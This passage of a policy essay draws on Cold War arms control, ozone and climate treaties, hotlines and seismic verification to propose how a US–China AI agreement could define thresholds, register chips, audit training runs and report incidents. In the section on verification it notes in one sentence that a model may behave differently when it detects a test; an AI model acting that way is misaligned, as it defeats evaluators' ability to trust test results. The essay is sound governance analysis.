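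The best evidence that a precedent can work without trust comes from the years between the two agreements. At a review meeting in Madrid that ended in September 1983, the 35 governments agreed on the terms of a new conference. Its measures had to be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable and applicable to the whole of Europe. In *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, a study of British, French and American archives, Kosaka finds that the Soviet side wanted the conference mainly to hinder NATO's deployment of new missiles, and had tried to keep the terms vague. Also in September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. By the end of November, Soviet negotiators had walked out of the missile talks, and when the new conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984, it was the only East–West arms negotiation left.

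For eighteen months, the Soviet delegation argued for broad declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, while NATO argued for concrete measures. The Madrid terms favoured NATO because they required "adequate forms of verification", and a declaration of intent cannot be verified. The negotiators eventually opened their inspection rules by quoting that requirement, which Moscow had accepted three years earlier, when relations were close to their worst.

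The rules on how many inspections to allow also carried over. NATO, with sixteen members, wanted an active quota, which limits how many inspections each state may request. The Warsaw Pact, with seven, wanted a passive quota, which limits how many each state must receive. British and Soviet diplomats settled on a passive quota of three per state each year, so the Warsaw Pact would never have to admit more than 21 a year. No state had to accept more than one inspection a year from the same country.

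Negotiators of the CFE treaty kept the passive quota and made it much larger. Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*, a state with 100 declared units and sites had to accept up to 20 inspections in the first 120 days, 10 a year while it cut its forces, 20 in the 120 days after the cuts, and 15 a year from then on. The negotiators also kept a limit on how much of the quota any one country could use, at half the yearly total.

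Reusing a term from an earlier agreement can hide a weaker commitment, as happened with another Stockholm term, the "specified area". At Stockholm it meant a zone, large enough for an army-sized exercise, that inspectors could name and the host could not refuse. CFE negotiators kept the term for inspections outside declared sites, but capped the area at 65 square kilometres. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, they also let the host refuse.

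### Was it Gorbachev?

Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985 could explain most of this even without Helsinki. *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021) attributes the Soviet acceptance of inspection to Gorbachev, his new foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and the diplomat negotiating in Stockholm. Together they overrode the army and the KGB. Kosaka describes a Politburo meeting on 26 June 1986 at which Gorbachev backed the negotiator against Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff. Two months later, Akhromeyev himself went to Stockholm to announce that Moscow would accept inspectors.

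Gorbachev's government had also offered inspection elsewhere before agreeing to it in Stockholm. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that in February 1986 General Nikolai Chervov said the Soviet Union would destroy its SS-20 missiles in Europe in front of international inspectors if NATO did the same with its own. The inspections in the 1987 missile treaty may therefore have come from the same change of policy that led to the Stockholm text, rather than from the text itself.

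The West's own fallback position is even stronger evidence that the Madrid terms might have produced an agreement without on-site inspection if Gorbachev had not intervened. In the spring of 1986, most diplomats in Stockholm thought an agreement had at best an even chance. West Germany drew up a compromise that replaced on-site inspection with better treatment for observers, and an amended version became the basis of NATO's position.

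Many people at the time expected the concession to carry over to other negotiations. One Western diplomat told the Los Angeles Times that it could have "heavy implications" for other disarmament talks (*Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*), and Kosaka credits Stockholm with opening the way to inspection in several later treaties. Lars-Erik Lundin, who worked in the Swedish foreign ministry's disarmament department during the conference, calls inspection a "breakthrough in principle" in *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* (2019). But he urges extreme caution about what caused the end of the Cold War and points out that much of the disarmament that followed was unilateral.

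Gorbachev's change of policy probably explains why Moscow accepted inspectors, since the Helsinki measures had been in place for ten years without leading to any inspections. The earlier agreements better explain the form that inspection took and the speed of the final talks. When he changed the policy, a conference was already meeting and its categories were settled, so there was little left to negotiate except numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that NATO made most of the concessions on the last number, the size of exercise that required notice. NATO's military advisers did not think the difference mattered much.

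A government that has come to tolerate a procedure can reject it again when its interests or leaders change. Russia came to regard the CFE inspections as too intrusive and tried to obstruct them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022). NATO's members suspended their own participation in November 2023.

### Ozone and climate

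The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, of March 1985, is a framework convention. In such a treaty, states recognise a problem, promise to study it and set up regular meetings, but leave binding limits to later agreements called protocols. Negotiators had tried to include limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial gases suspected of destroying ozone, but the United States and its allies wanted to ban their use in spray cans, while the European Community wanted to cap production capacity. They could not agree, so they signed a convention with no limits and a separate resolution calling for talks on a CFC protocol, if possible by 1987.

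Governments met the deadline with the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Its preamble repeats the duty in the 1985 Vienna Convention to take "appropriate measures" against harm "resulting or likely to result" from human activities. The word "likely" mattered because scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer. A government that had signed the convention could hardly argue two years later that it would act only on proof.

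Much else changed between the two signatures. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1986, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so American companies had reason to want similar rules for their foreign competitors.

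The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica only partly explains the Montreal Protocol, because researchers confirmed the role of CFCs after the negotiations had ended. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the talks had not relied on the discovery, although it is hard to believe that the news had no effect on the politicians behind the delegates. Substitutes and commercial interests probably had more influence on the depth of the cuts. Because of the convention, governments already had an agreed duty, a forum and a deadline when those interests shifted. The protocol followed the convention by thirty months, which is very fast for a global treaty.

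Montreal's negotiators then made it easier to tighten the limits than it had been to agree on them. Under the adjustment procedure, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption could tighten the limits on gases already covered, and the change would bind every party. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000.

Diplomats used the same framework design for the climate in 1992, with far weaker results. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change aims to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but governments set no numerical threshold for "dangerous". Developed countries accepted only an aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set the first binding targets, which took effect in 2005 without the United States. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments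 went back to letting each country choose its own target. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1992.

Two early choices made matters worse. The 1992 climate convention lists developed countries that have heavier duties, and negotiators carried that division into Kyoto, which set no targets for China or any other developing country. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries from targets, and within a decade China was the world's largest emitter. Governments also failed to agree on a voting rule at their first conference in 1995. They have worked by consensus ever since, so a few objectors can hold up a decision that parties to the ozone treaty could have put to a vote.

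Even with better drafting, climate talks would have been much harder than ozone talks. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, which were a small part of the economy, and replacements were already being developed. Every country burned fossil fuels, however, and had no cheap substitute in 1992. As with CFCs, only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, but governments expect those models to matter to their whole economies and armed forces, as fossil fuels did. An AI framework convention would therefore not guarantee a later agreement like the Montreal Protocol.

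### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was an attempt to settle the easier problem first. Diplomats had been trying to ban chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed separating them, because governments considered biological weapons less useful and so easier to give up. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty.

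The major powers accepted the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention without a way to verify compliance because little seemed to be at stake. A British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use, but the final text has no such procedure. A party that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people by the 1980s. Genetic engineering, which emerged within a year or two of the signing, made biological weapons far more dangerous than the negotiators had assumed.

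The parties have tried to correct the omission. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year, but for decades fewer than half of them did. In the 1990s they negotiated a protocol with declarations and visits to laboratories, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheaters while exposing commercial and defence secrets. When those talks collapsed, the 1972 text remained in force without verification, so any government that opposed inspections could avoid them by continuing to reject changes.

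The difficulty of checking for biological weapons explains why inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 would have been weaker than chemical ones, but it doesn't fully explain why there are none. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous agent with the same equipment it uses to make vaccines, so even a determined negotiator might have failed to write a reliable inspection system. But the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also covers materials with ordinary industrial uses, and it has inspectors. Supporters of biological inspections could have withheld their signatures until the treaty included them, but had no comparable leverage after signing.

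### What to write into a first AI agreement

Imbrie and Kania propose that the powers begin with common definitions, and the European cases suggest a practical reason. Negotiators could lower the threshold for giving notice of military exercises from 25,000 troops to 13,000 because both sides were already counting troops. If the Helsinki text had mentioned only "major" exercises, they would first have had to agree on what to count. An AI agreement could similarly define a large training run by the computing power it uses. The threshold will go out of date as developers learn to get more from the same computing power, so it belongs in an annex that the parties can revise without renegotiating the rest of the agreement.

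When a scheduled review of an agreement fails, the old text usually stays in force, which favors whichever party prefers it. This is true of the Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties have held review conferences since 1980, and of the climate convention, whose parties meet every year. The parties to the Montreal Protocol solved this problem with majority votes, but that can't work for an agreement between only Washington and Beijing. The nearest equivalent is an expiry date, which means a government that likes the agreement has to negotiate again to keep it. When relations are bad, though, both governments might let a useful agreement lapse. Negotiators could instead put the expiry date on the exemptions, so that an exclusion for military systems, for example, would end unless both sides renewed it. A government that cares about the exclusion may refuse to sign for that reason.

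The checking procedure can start small. Each government might have the right to demand a written explanation of a suspected AI incident three times a year, with an answer due in ten days. It is worth copying the Stockholm text's rule that a dispute over the reasons for a request cannot delay the inspection. Three explanations a year would verify almost nothing, just as three inspections a year could not have revealed everything the Soviet army was doing. But they would establish that each side may ask and the other must answer, and later negotiators could argue about how many requests to allow. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons has no definitions, review date or checking procedure.

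A vague agreement can do more harm than no agreement. Suppose the two governments promise "appropriate" testing of frontier models before release. If critics later demand independent testing, each government can reply that it already tests appropriately and that its rival has accepted this as the standard. Companies that dislike outside testers can give the same reply. Without the agreement, officials would have to defend having no standard.

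The Vienna Convention was just as vague about "appropriate measures", but the diplomats who signed it also specified a protocol that still had to be negotiated and set a date for it. The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention similarly included a clause committing the parties to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, and 21 years later governments signed one that provided for inspections. The negotiators included no such clause about inspections for biological weapons.

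## How early cooperation leaves channels, experts and verification tools

Negotiators can copy a clause quickly, but the experts, instruments and channels it relies on take much longer to build. Inspections require trained inspectors and instruments that both sides accept, and reporting an accident does little good if nobody in the other capital answers. Advocates of starting small hope that early agreements will leave these in place for later ones. The Cold War offers several examples, but the channels that the United States and China have spent more than 25 years building have mostly failed in a crisis.

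### The Moscow–Washington hotline

The Moscow-Washington hotline agreement was about as low-stakes as an agreement between nuclear powers can be, since it limited no weapons and revealed no secrets. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace the idea to 1958, when Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested it to American officials. Both governments liked it, but talks stalled until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 showed how slowly their leaders' messages travelled. The two governments signed the agreement in June 1963.

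The *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* (Atomic Archive) required each government to keep the link running on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The link used teletype, which prints text, because officials feared that leaders speaking by telephone might lose their tempers or be mistranslated.

The first substantive message on the Washington-Moscow hotline came on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt. The State Department's *Editorial Note* counts twenty messages by the end of the war on 10 June. The most useful exchange followed an Israeli attack on an American ship, the USS Liberty, on 8 June. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Without the message, Soviet or Egyptian officers might have mistaken the flights for an attack.

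Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to threaten action, "including military", unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. The leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Johnson did not threaten back, but replied that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and was about to stop fighting. A fast line can carry ultimatums as quickly as reassurance. Simon and Simon give much of the credit for the outcome to level-headed American officials.

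They also find that the line worked poorly for negotiating. Kosygin didn't use it during the three weeks in which the crisis built up. On 6 June, his message left Moscow about ten hours after the Soviet leadership had agreed on its contents, and by the time Johnson's answer arrived, their ambassadors in New York were already bargaining. On 10 June, a KGB officer arranged a lunch to find out how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened, but the leaders had finished their exchange before the lunch took place.

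A small channel can give a leader an excuse to avoid larger cooperation. When Johnson proposed yearly summits later that month, Kosygin turned him down, saying Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk.

### Two agreements about encounters at sea

By the late 1960s, Soviet and American warships were bumping each other and staging mock attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber making close passes at an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. Under its main rules, ships had to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and stay out of the way of carriers launching aircraft. Crews could not simulate attacks or shine lights at the bridges of the other side's ships, and pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*).

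The Soviet side had also wanted fixed minimum distances. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks the agreement was possible only because Moscow settled for general rules of conduct and a promise that it could bring up the question of distances again. The navies also agreed on how to handle breaches. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they passed information about incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review them. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began With a Lie* (2016) credits the first review with producing a 1973 protocol that extended the agreement to merchant ships.

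Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. He takes the figure from an article by a retired admiral, Eric McVadon, and gives no count from either navy. Relations were also improving in 1972, so the Incidents at Sea Agreement may not explain the whole drop. Better evidence comes from the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when nearly 150 Soviet and American warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident.

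The annual reviews also survived the end of détente. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the head of the American navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then claim the Americans had breached the agreement and demand a new negotiation. He added that the review was the proper place to complain about the harassment. The delegation went but declined the more lavish entertainment.

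In 1983, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the U.S. Navy had also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. A later article by Winkler for the U.S. Naval Institute quotes an American diplomat who heard a Soviet admiral admit that a pilot had broken the rules and promise to punish him. The admiral could speak this openly because the meetings were private.

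American and Russian delegations were still holding the reviews in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019). By then the agreement had done what its negotiators designed it to do, but it had never led to a treaty limiting the size of either fleet. Its success gave neither navy a reason to want fewer ships.

The 1998 maritime agreement between the American and Chinese defence ministries set up meetings but no rules of behaviour. Its text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), provides for annual meetings, working groups and special meetings, but both sides must agree on every agenda item, so either can block any subject. It also has no list of forbidden manoeuvres that the delegations could use to judge a complaint. The two ministries agreed on rules of behaviour only in 2014 and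 2015.

Pedrozo, who helped negotiate the 1998 agreement and opposed a US–China version of the 1972 agreement, complains that Chinese delegates used the meetings to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan and surveillance near China's coast. A legal dispute lay behind this, as Washington holds that its forces may operate in another country's exclusive economic zone (up to 200 nautical miles from the coast), while Beijing claims a right to restrict them. The Soviet Union had a global navy, so it largely shared the American interest in open seas.

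On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about seventy miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry in Beijing took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. According to an account in the Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, President Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang Zemin and failed. The two countries used their 1998 agreement on military maritime consultation only afterwards, at a special meeting in Guam that September.

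Since 2001, Chinese warships have confronted American ships less often, but fishing boats, cargo ships and civilian patrol vessels have taken their place. Two cargo ships, directed by Chinese government vessels, stopped in front of the USNS Impeccable in March 2009 and forced it to brake. Pedrozo points out that a rule for navies would not have covered these cargo ships. An AI agreement that bound only government laboratories would have a similar gap, because private companies build most of the leading models.

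### Why some calls go unanswered

In 2008, the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link. It works more like a procedure for requesting a call than a hotline, and Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reports that the other side has 48 hours or more to respond. Within hours of the United States shooting down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The Chinese ministry refused, saying the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

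The equipment worked. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff picked up test calls and accepted holiday greetings, but when Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders and never called back. Years of harmless calls had not created a habit of answering difficult ones, which suggests that routine contact alone is not enough.

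A common explanation for China's reluctance to talk is that its officers lack the authority, but this can't fully explain it. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists centralised decision-making first among its three reasons, and centralisation does make a quick conversation between generals difficult. However, Simon and Simon think the Soviet leadership probably drafted most or all of Kosygin's messages collectively, and Kosygin still answered within hours when he wanted to.

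RSIS also suggests that Chinese leaders see security talks as endorsing American operations near their coast, and that Chinese strategists think they can exploit a crisis for political ends. Freeman and McFarland describe a similar view, in which a hotline encourages the United States to take more risks, as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Beijing has little reason to make American surveillance flights safer if it wants them to stop.

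The link did work in the autumn of 2020. Beijing feared that President Trump might start a military crisis before the election, and General Mark Milley used the link to assure his counterpart that this would not happen. Freeman and McFarland contrast this with the 2023 balloon incident. In 2020 the Chinese side badly wanted to know what Washington intended, but during the balloon incident it had a grievance and could express it by refusing to talk. Governments seem to answer when they need the information and can take the call without conceding a disputed point.

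An AI line has an advantage here, because a government whose banks or power grid might be next would want to hear about a runaway system. But it would be slower to answer a caller who accused it of releasing the system. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes an AI incident line that American officials said they were planning in September 2026, and the line's designers could allow for this delay. Freeman and McFarland favour a text-based line on which a junior officer can confirm receipt without replying for the government. Regular private reviews, like those between the navies, would let each side raise complaints without going to the press.

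Even regular meetings can lapse. Talks under the 1998 US-China agreement stopped after December 2021 and resumed in Honolulu in April 2024 (VOV World, *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety*). Winkler suggests in his U.S. Naval Institute article that the level of an agreement matters. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement bound the two governments, whereas the 1998 one binds only the two defense ministries, and China's leaders have repeatedly ordered their ministry to break off contact.

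### Scientists who knew one another

The Milley call in 2020 succeeded partly because retired officers and scholars in Track II dialogues had already told the Pentagon what Beijing feared. The best-known Cold War network of this kind, the Pugwash Conferences, began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from both blocs and elsewhere met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The scientists had no power to negotiate. Governments did little more than let them travel, but gained advisers who knew their counterparts and had already heard the other side's objections.

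In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed placing sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", on each other's territory to detect underground nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea that December and offered two or three inspections a year, but the United States wanted at least seven. The governments couldn't agree on a number, and the test-ban treaty they signed in August 1963 didn't cover underground tests.

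The scientists' largest claim to influence is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Such defences can be dangerous because they help a country that strikes first far more than one that is attacked by surprise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side has 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 200. If the rival attacks first, 800 missiles get through. But a side that strikes first and destroys 800 of the rival's missiles can stop the remaining 200 and escape retaliation completely. To land 200 missiles after such an attack, the rival would need to double its arsenal, assuming the attacker still destroyed four-fifths of it.

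Emanuel Adler argued in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) that a small American community of strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control around 1960. In his account, some of them or their allies then took jobs under President Kennedy, and their ideas reached Moscow partly through Pugwash and similar meetings. Adler called such a group an epistemic community, meaning experts who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it.

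The timing fits his account. Kosygin rejected the case against missile defence when American officials made it to him in June 1967, but five years later his government signed the treaty. The Soviet leadership had other reasons to change its mind, though. Its own system around Moscow was expensive and worked poorly, and after 1969 the leadership faced an American programme with better technology. The experts' influence probably explains why both governments saw a limit on defences as stabilising. It is much harder to separate their influence on the decision to accept a limit from the effects of cost and fear of the American programme.

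Shared understanding doesn't bind a later government. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, under officials who thought its Cold War reasoning was outdated.

Governments can also build an institution for experts. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), founded in 1972 and based near Vienna, brought together researchers from both Cold War blocs to work on shared problems such as energy and pollution. The Reagan administration ended American government funding in 1982, partly because it feared Soviet spying. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes IIASA as a model for a joint AI safety institute, but it is too optimistic in arguing that espionage never became a major problem because the research wasn't secret.

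IIASA's most useful product for diplomats was a computer model that estimated how much of each European country's sulphur pollution fell on its neighbours, and what it would cost to reduce the damage. Negotiators used the model to set different national targets in a 1994 protocol, and could argue about those targets without first arguing about whose figures to believe. An agreed method of testing AI models would allow roughly the same.

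Expert networks can weaken as their members age, change jobs and lose funding. Freeman and McFarland both worked at the United States Institute of Peace before it closed. They say that its closure and the deep cuts at the Wilson Center damaged the contacts that helped in 2020.

### Measuring nuclear explosions together

In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could detect underground explosions by sharing seismic data. The group could discuss how to monitor a test ban but not whether to have one, so governments that opposed a ban could let their scientists attend.

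The scientists then tested their designs in three trials. In late 1984, more than thirty countries exchanged basic measurements, such as when a tremor reached each station and how strong it was. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings, which four data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed in parallel. Reconciling the four sets of results was cumbersome, so the group switched to a single centre. The third trial began in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which they finished the following year. The treaty's monitoring network grew out of that design.

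Seismologists spent almost twenty years preparing a system to detect nuclear tests, and negotiating the test-ban treaty then took less than three. Governments came to want a ban more because of the end of the Cold War than because of the seismologists' work, but when they did, they had a tested system available. The treaty has never entered into force, because the United States, China and several other required states haven't ratified it, yet the monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

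The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 shows how a joint experiment can settle a specific technical dispute. The treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States didn't ratify it for sixteen years. American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, and the evidence depended on the rock beneath the test site.

Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from the magnitude of its tremor. One common formula for the magnitude at the Nevada test site is 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀*Y*, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. For the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, where harder, colder rock transmits waves better, it is 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀*Y*. A 150-kiloton explosion therefore has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Kazakh tremor would estimate about 470 kilotons and report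 a flagrant violation. American analysts did correct for the difference, but they disagreed about how large the correction should be.

In 1986, private scientists from an American environmental group worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site. The two governments followed in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada in August and Americans measured one at Semipalatinsk in September. They used seismometers and a cable buried close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and scientists can calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens.

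In June 1990 the governments signed a new protocol that allowed such measurements, and the treaty entered into force that December. The experiment had removed Washington's stated objection, although Gorbachev's willingness to admit foreign scientists mattered at least as much. The last Soviet nuclear test had already taken place in October, so American scientists never took measurements on Soviet soil under the protocol.

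### What an agreement on advanced AI would need

The most ambitious version of this idea for AI is the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher (2025) propose in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development if governments decide to. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of present trends. They argue that people who reject a halt today should still want the ability to impose one. The seismologists in Geneva likewise prepared the means before governments had decided to use them.

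An agreement limiting advanced AI would need at least five things, and no single early step would supply them all. The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons supplied none of them.

| Need | Early step that would help build it | Early step that would add nothing to it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions of dangerous capability | Drafting a glossary with thresholds and worked examples | A hotline |
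| Tests that both sides trust | Running the same tests on the same public model in both countries | A joint statement promising "appropriate" testing |
| Ways to count and locate chips | A trial register covering one data centre in each country | A glossary |
| Ways to check large training runs | A joint measurement of a run whose size the host knows | An exchange of published safety research |
| Secure reporting | An incident line with receipts, deadlines and regular reviews | A yearly conference |

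Work on definitions and tests is the furthest along, but mostly among the United States and its allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a network of government AI safety institutes from the United States, Britain, Japan and other mainly allied countries. China was not a member. Tests that allies have refined among themselves may be excellent, but Chinese officials would have reason to doubt them, just as Soviet officials would have had reason to doubt a seismic network designed by NATO. Testing AI is also harder than measuring a nuclear explosion, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

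For chips, Belfield proposes starting with unique serial numbers and a register, then adding random audits and eventually security features in the chips. The supply chain helps because, he notes, only one to three companies carry out many of its steps, while the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A register would be less useful if China made most of its own chips and declined to list them.

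A chip's location is fairly easy to check if its owner cooperates. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia had built optional software of this kind by the end of 2025. But that July, after American lawmakers proposed compulsory tracking, China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. If one government designs a tool to enforce its export controls, the other is unlikely to trust it, even if the engineering is identical to that of a tool they designed together.

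Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing else about the work. If a data centre is secretly using 5% of its supposedly idle chips, challenging 60 of them will catch at least one about 95% of the time. If it is using only 1%, the auditor needs to challenge about 300 for the same confidence. The method can't detect data centres that the auditor doesn't know about.

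Estimating the size of a run raises a problem like the one with Kazakh rock. Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that some regulators have used for extra scrutiny. An inspector knows that 30,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, ran for 100 days. At full speed they would have performed 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 30% of full speed, the run used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and was legal, but if they averaged 50%, it used 1.3 × 10²⁶ and broke the limit. Suspicious governments would certainly disagree about which percentage was right, and even honest inspectors could.

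The two governments could reduce this uncertainty with an AI version of the 1988 experiment. Each would host a training run on public data, let the other's engineers estimate its size from power readings and their own monitoring devices, and then disclose the true figure. The host might also hide some extra computation for the visitors to find. Neither side would need to reveal a frontier model, but both would have to admit foreign engineers to a data centre. The results would apply only to the kinds of chips and training methods tested.

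The equipment for such an experiment is still immature. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues set out six largely independent ways to verify large-scale AI work, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them and whistleblower programmes, but found that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. Barnett and Scher's open questions include which computing power governments would need to monitor after a halt and how to ensure that nobody used it to cheat. Belfield expected the institutions in his plan to take years or decades to build, and warned that his approach would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for huge data centres.

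Secure reporting needs less invention, but the reports must be protected, because a description of how a model failed may also show how to attack it. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, the one meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. A government will hesitate to send such a report through a channel that others can read, or to a rival that might use it in an attack. The first reports could leave out technical details and give only the type of system, the time of the failure, how far it is likely to spread and whether the sender has contained it. This is enough for the other side to start protecting itself, and a duty officer could send it without waiting for the country's leaders to agree on what happened.

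## Why success on small matters may not carry over

Working channels and tested instruments make a harder agreement easier to run once two governments want one. That does not show that early cooperation can also make them want one. The boldest claim that it can do so comes from the study of how Western Europe united after 1945.

### Spillover

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), David Mitrany argued that governments should try to end war by setting up separate international agencies for jobs they couldn't do well alone, such as coordinating railways, shipping or disease control, rather than by writing a constitution for the world. Each agency would have only the powers its job required, so no government would give up much at any one step. Mitrany hoped that as people came to depend on the agencies, they would care less about borders and have more to lose from a war. Political scientists call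 this approach functionalism.

Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, developed a theory of how one step in cooperation leads to another. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had founded in 1951. Mitrany had wanted to keep technical work apart from politics, but Haas doubted that this was possible and thought that politics helped drive the work forward. In the process he called spillover, merging one industry's markets created problems that governments could solve only by merging others, and the companies, unions and parties that gained from the first step then pressed for the next.

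The six governments had removed tariffs on coal, for instance, but railways still charged for a shipment as if it started a new journey at each border. Coal from different countries couldn't compete fairly until the governments dealt with rail rates too. Attitudes also changed. West Germany's Social Democrats voted against the coal and steel treaty but supported the common market, which the same six governments agreed to create in March 1957, six years after the first treaty.

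Cooperation on AI might start with a channel for reporting incidents. To use it, officials would need a common scale of severity, and disputes over the scale would make them want common tests. Companies that had paid for the tests would ask their governments to make competitors pay for them too. If this worked, early cooperation would change what governments and companies want, which a precedent or a hotline alone cannot do.

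The European record is weaker evidence than the dates suggest, because other forces also pushed the six governments together. The United States encouraged them, they feared the Soviet Union, and trade among them was growing quickly anyway. They had also tried to go straight to defence by signing a treaty in 1952 to create a common army, but the French National Assembly refused to ratify it in August 1954.

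### Where economic cooperation stops

In *Obstinate or Obsolete?*, Hoffmann (1966) argued that the method was bound to stall when it reached security. A government can accept a bad decision on tariffs because it expects to come out ahead over many decisions. On a vital issue, he thought, gains elsewhere, especially on lesser issues, can't make up for a loss, so a government would rather rely on itself, however uncertain that is, than enter a process whose outcome it can't control.

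Hoffmann also thought that early success had depended on leaving the purpose vague. Some supporters of European unity wanted a new great power, while others wanted to show that states could give up power politics. Both groups could vote for lower tariffs. Farm policy already made their disagreement harder to avoid, and they couldn't agree on foreign policy or defence without settling it. Washington and Beijing could likewise exchange testing methods without agreeing on whether limits should preserve the American lead. They couldn't agree on a cap for frontier models without settling that question, because the cap's timing would largely decide who gained from it.

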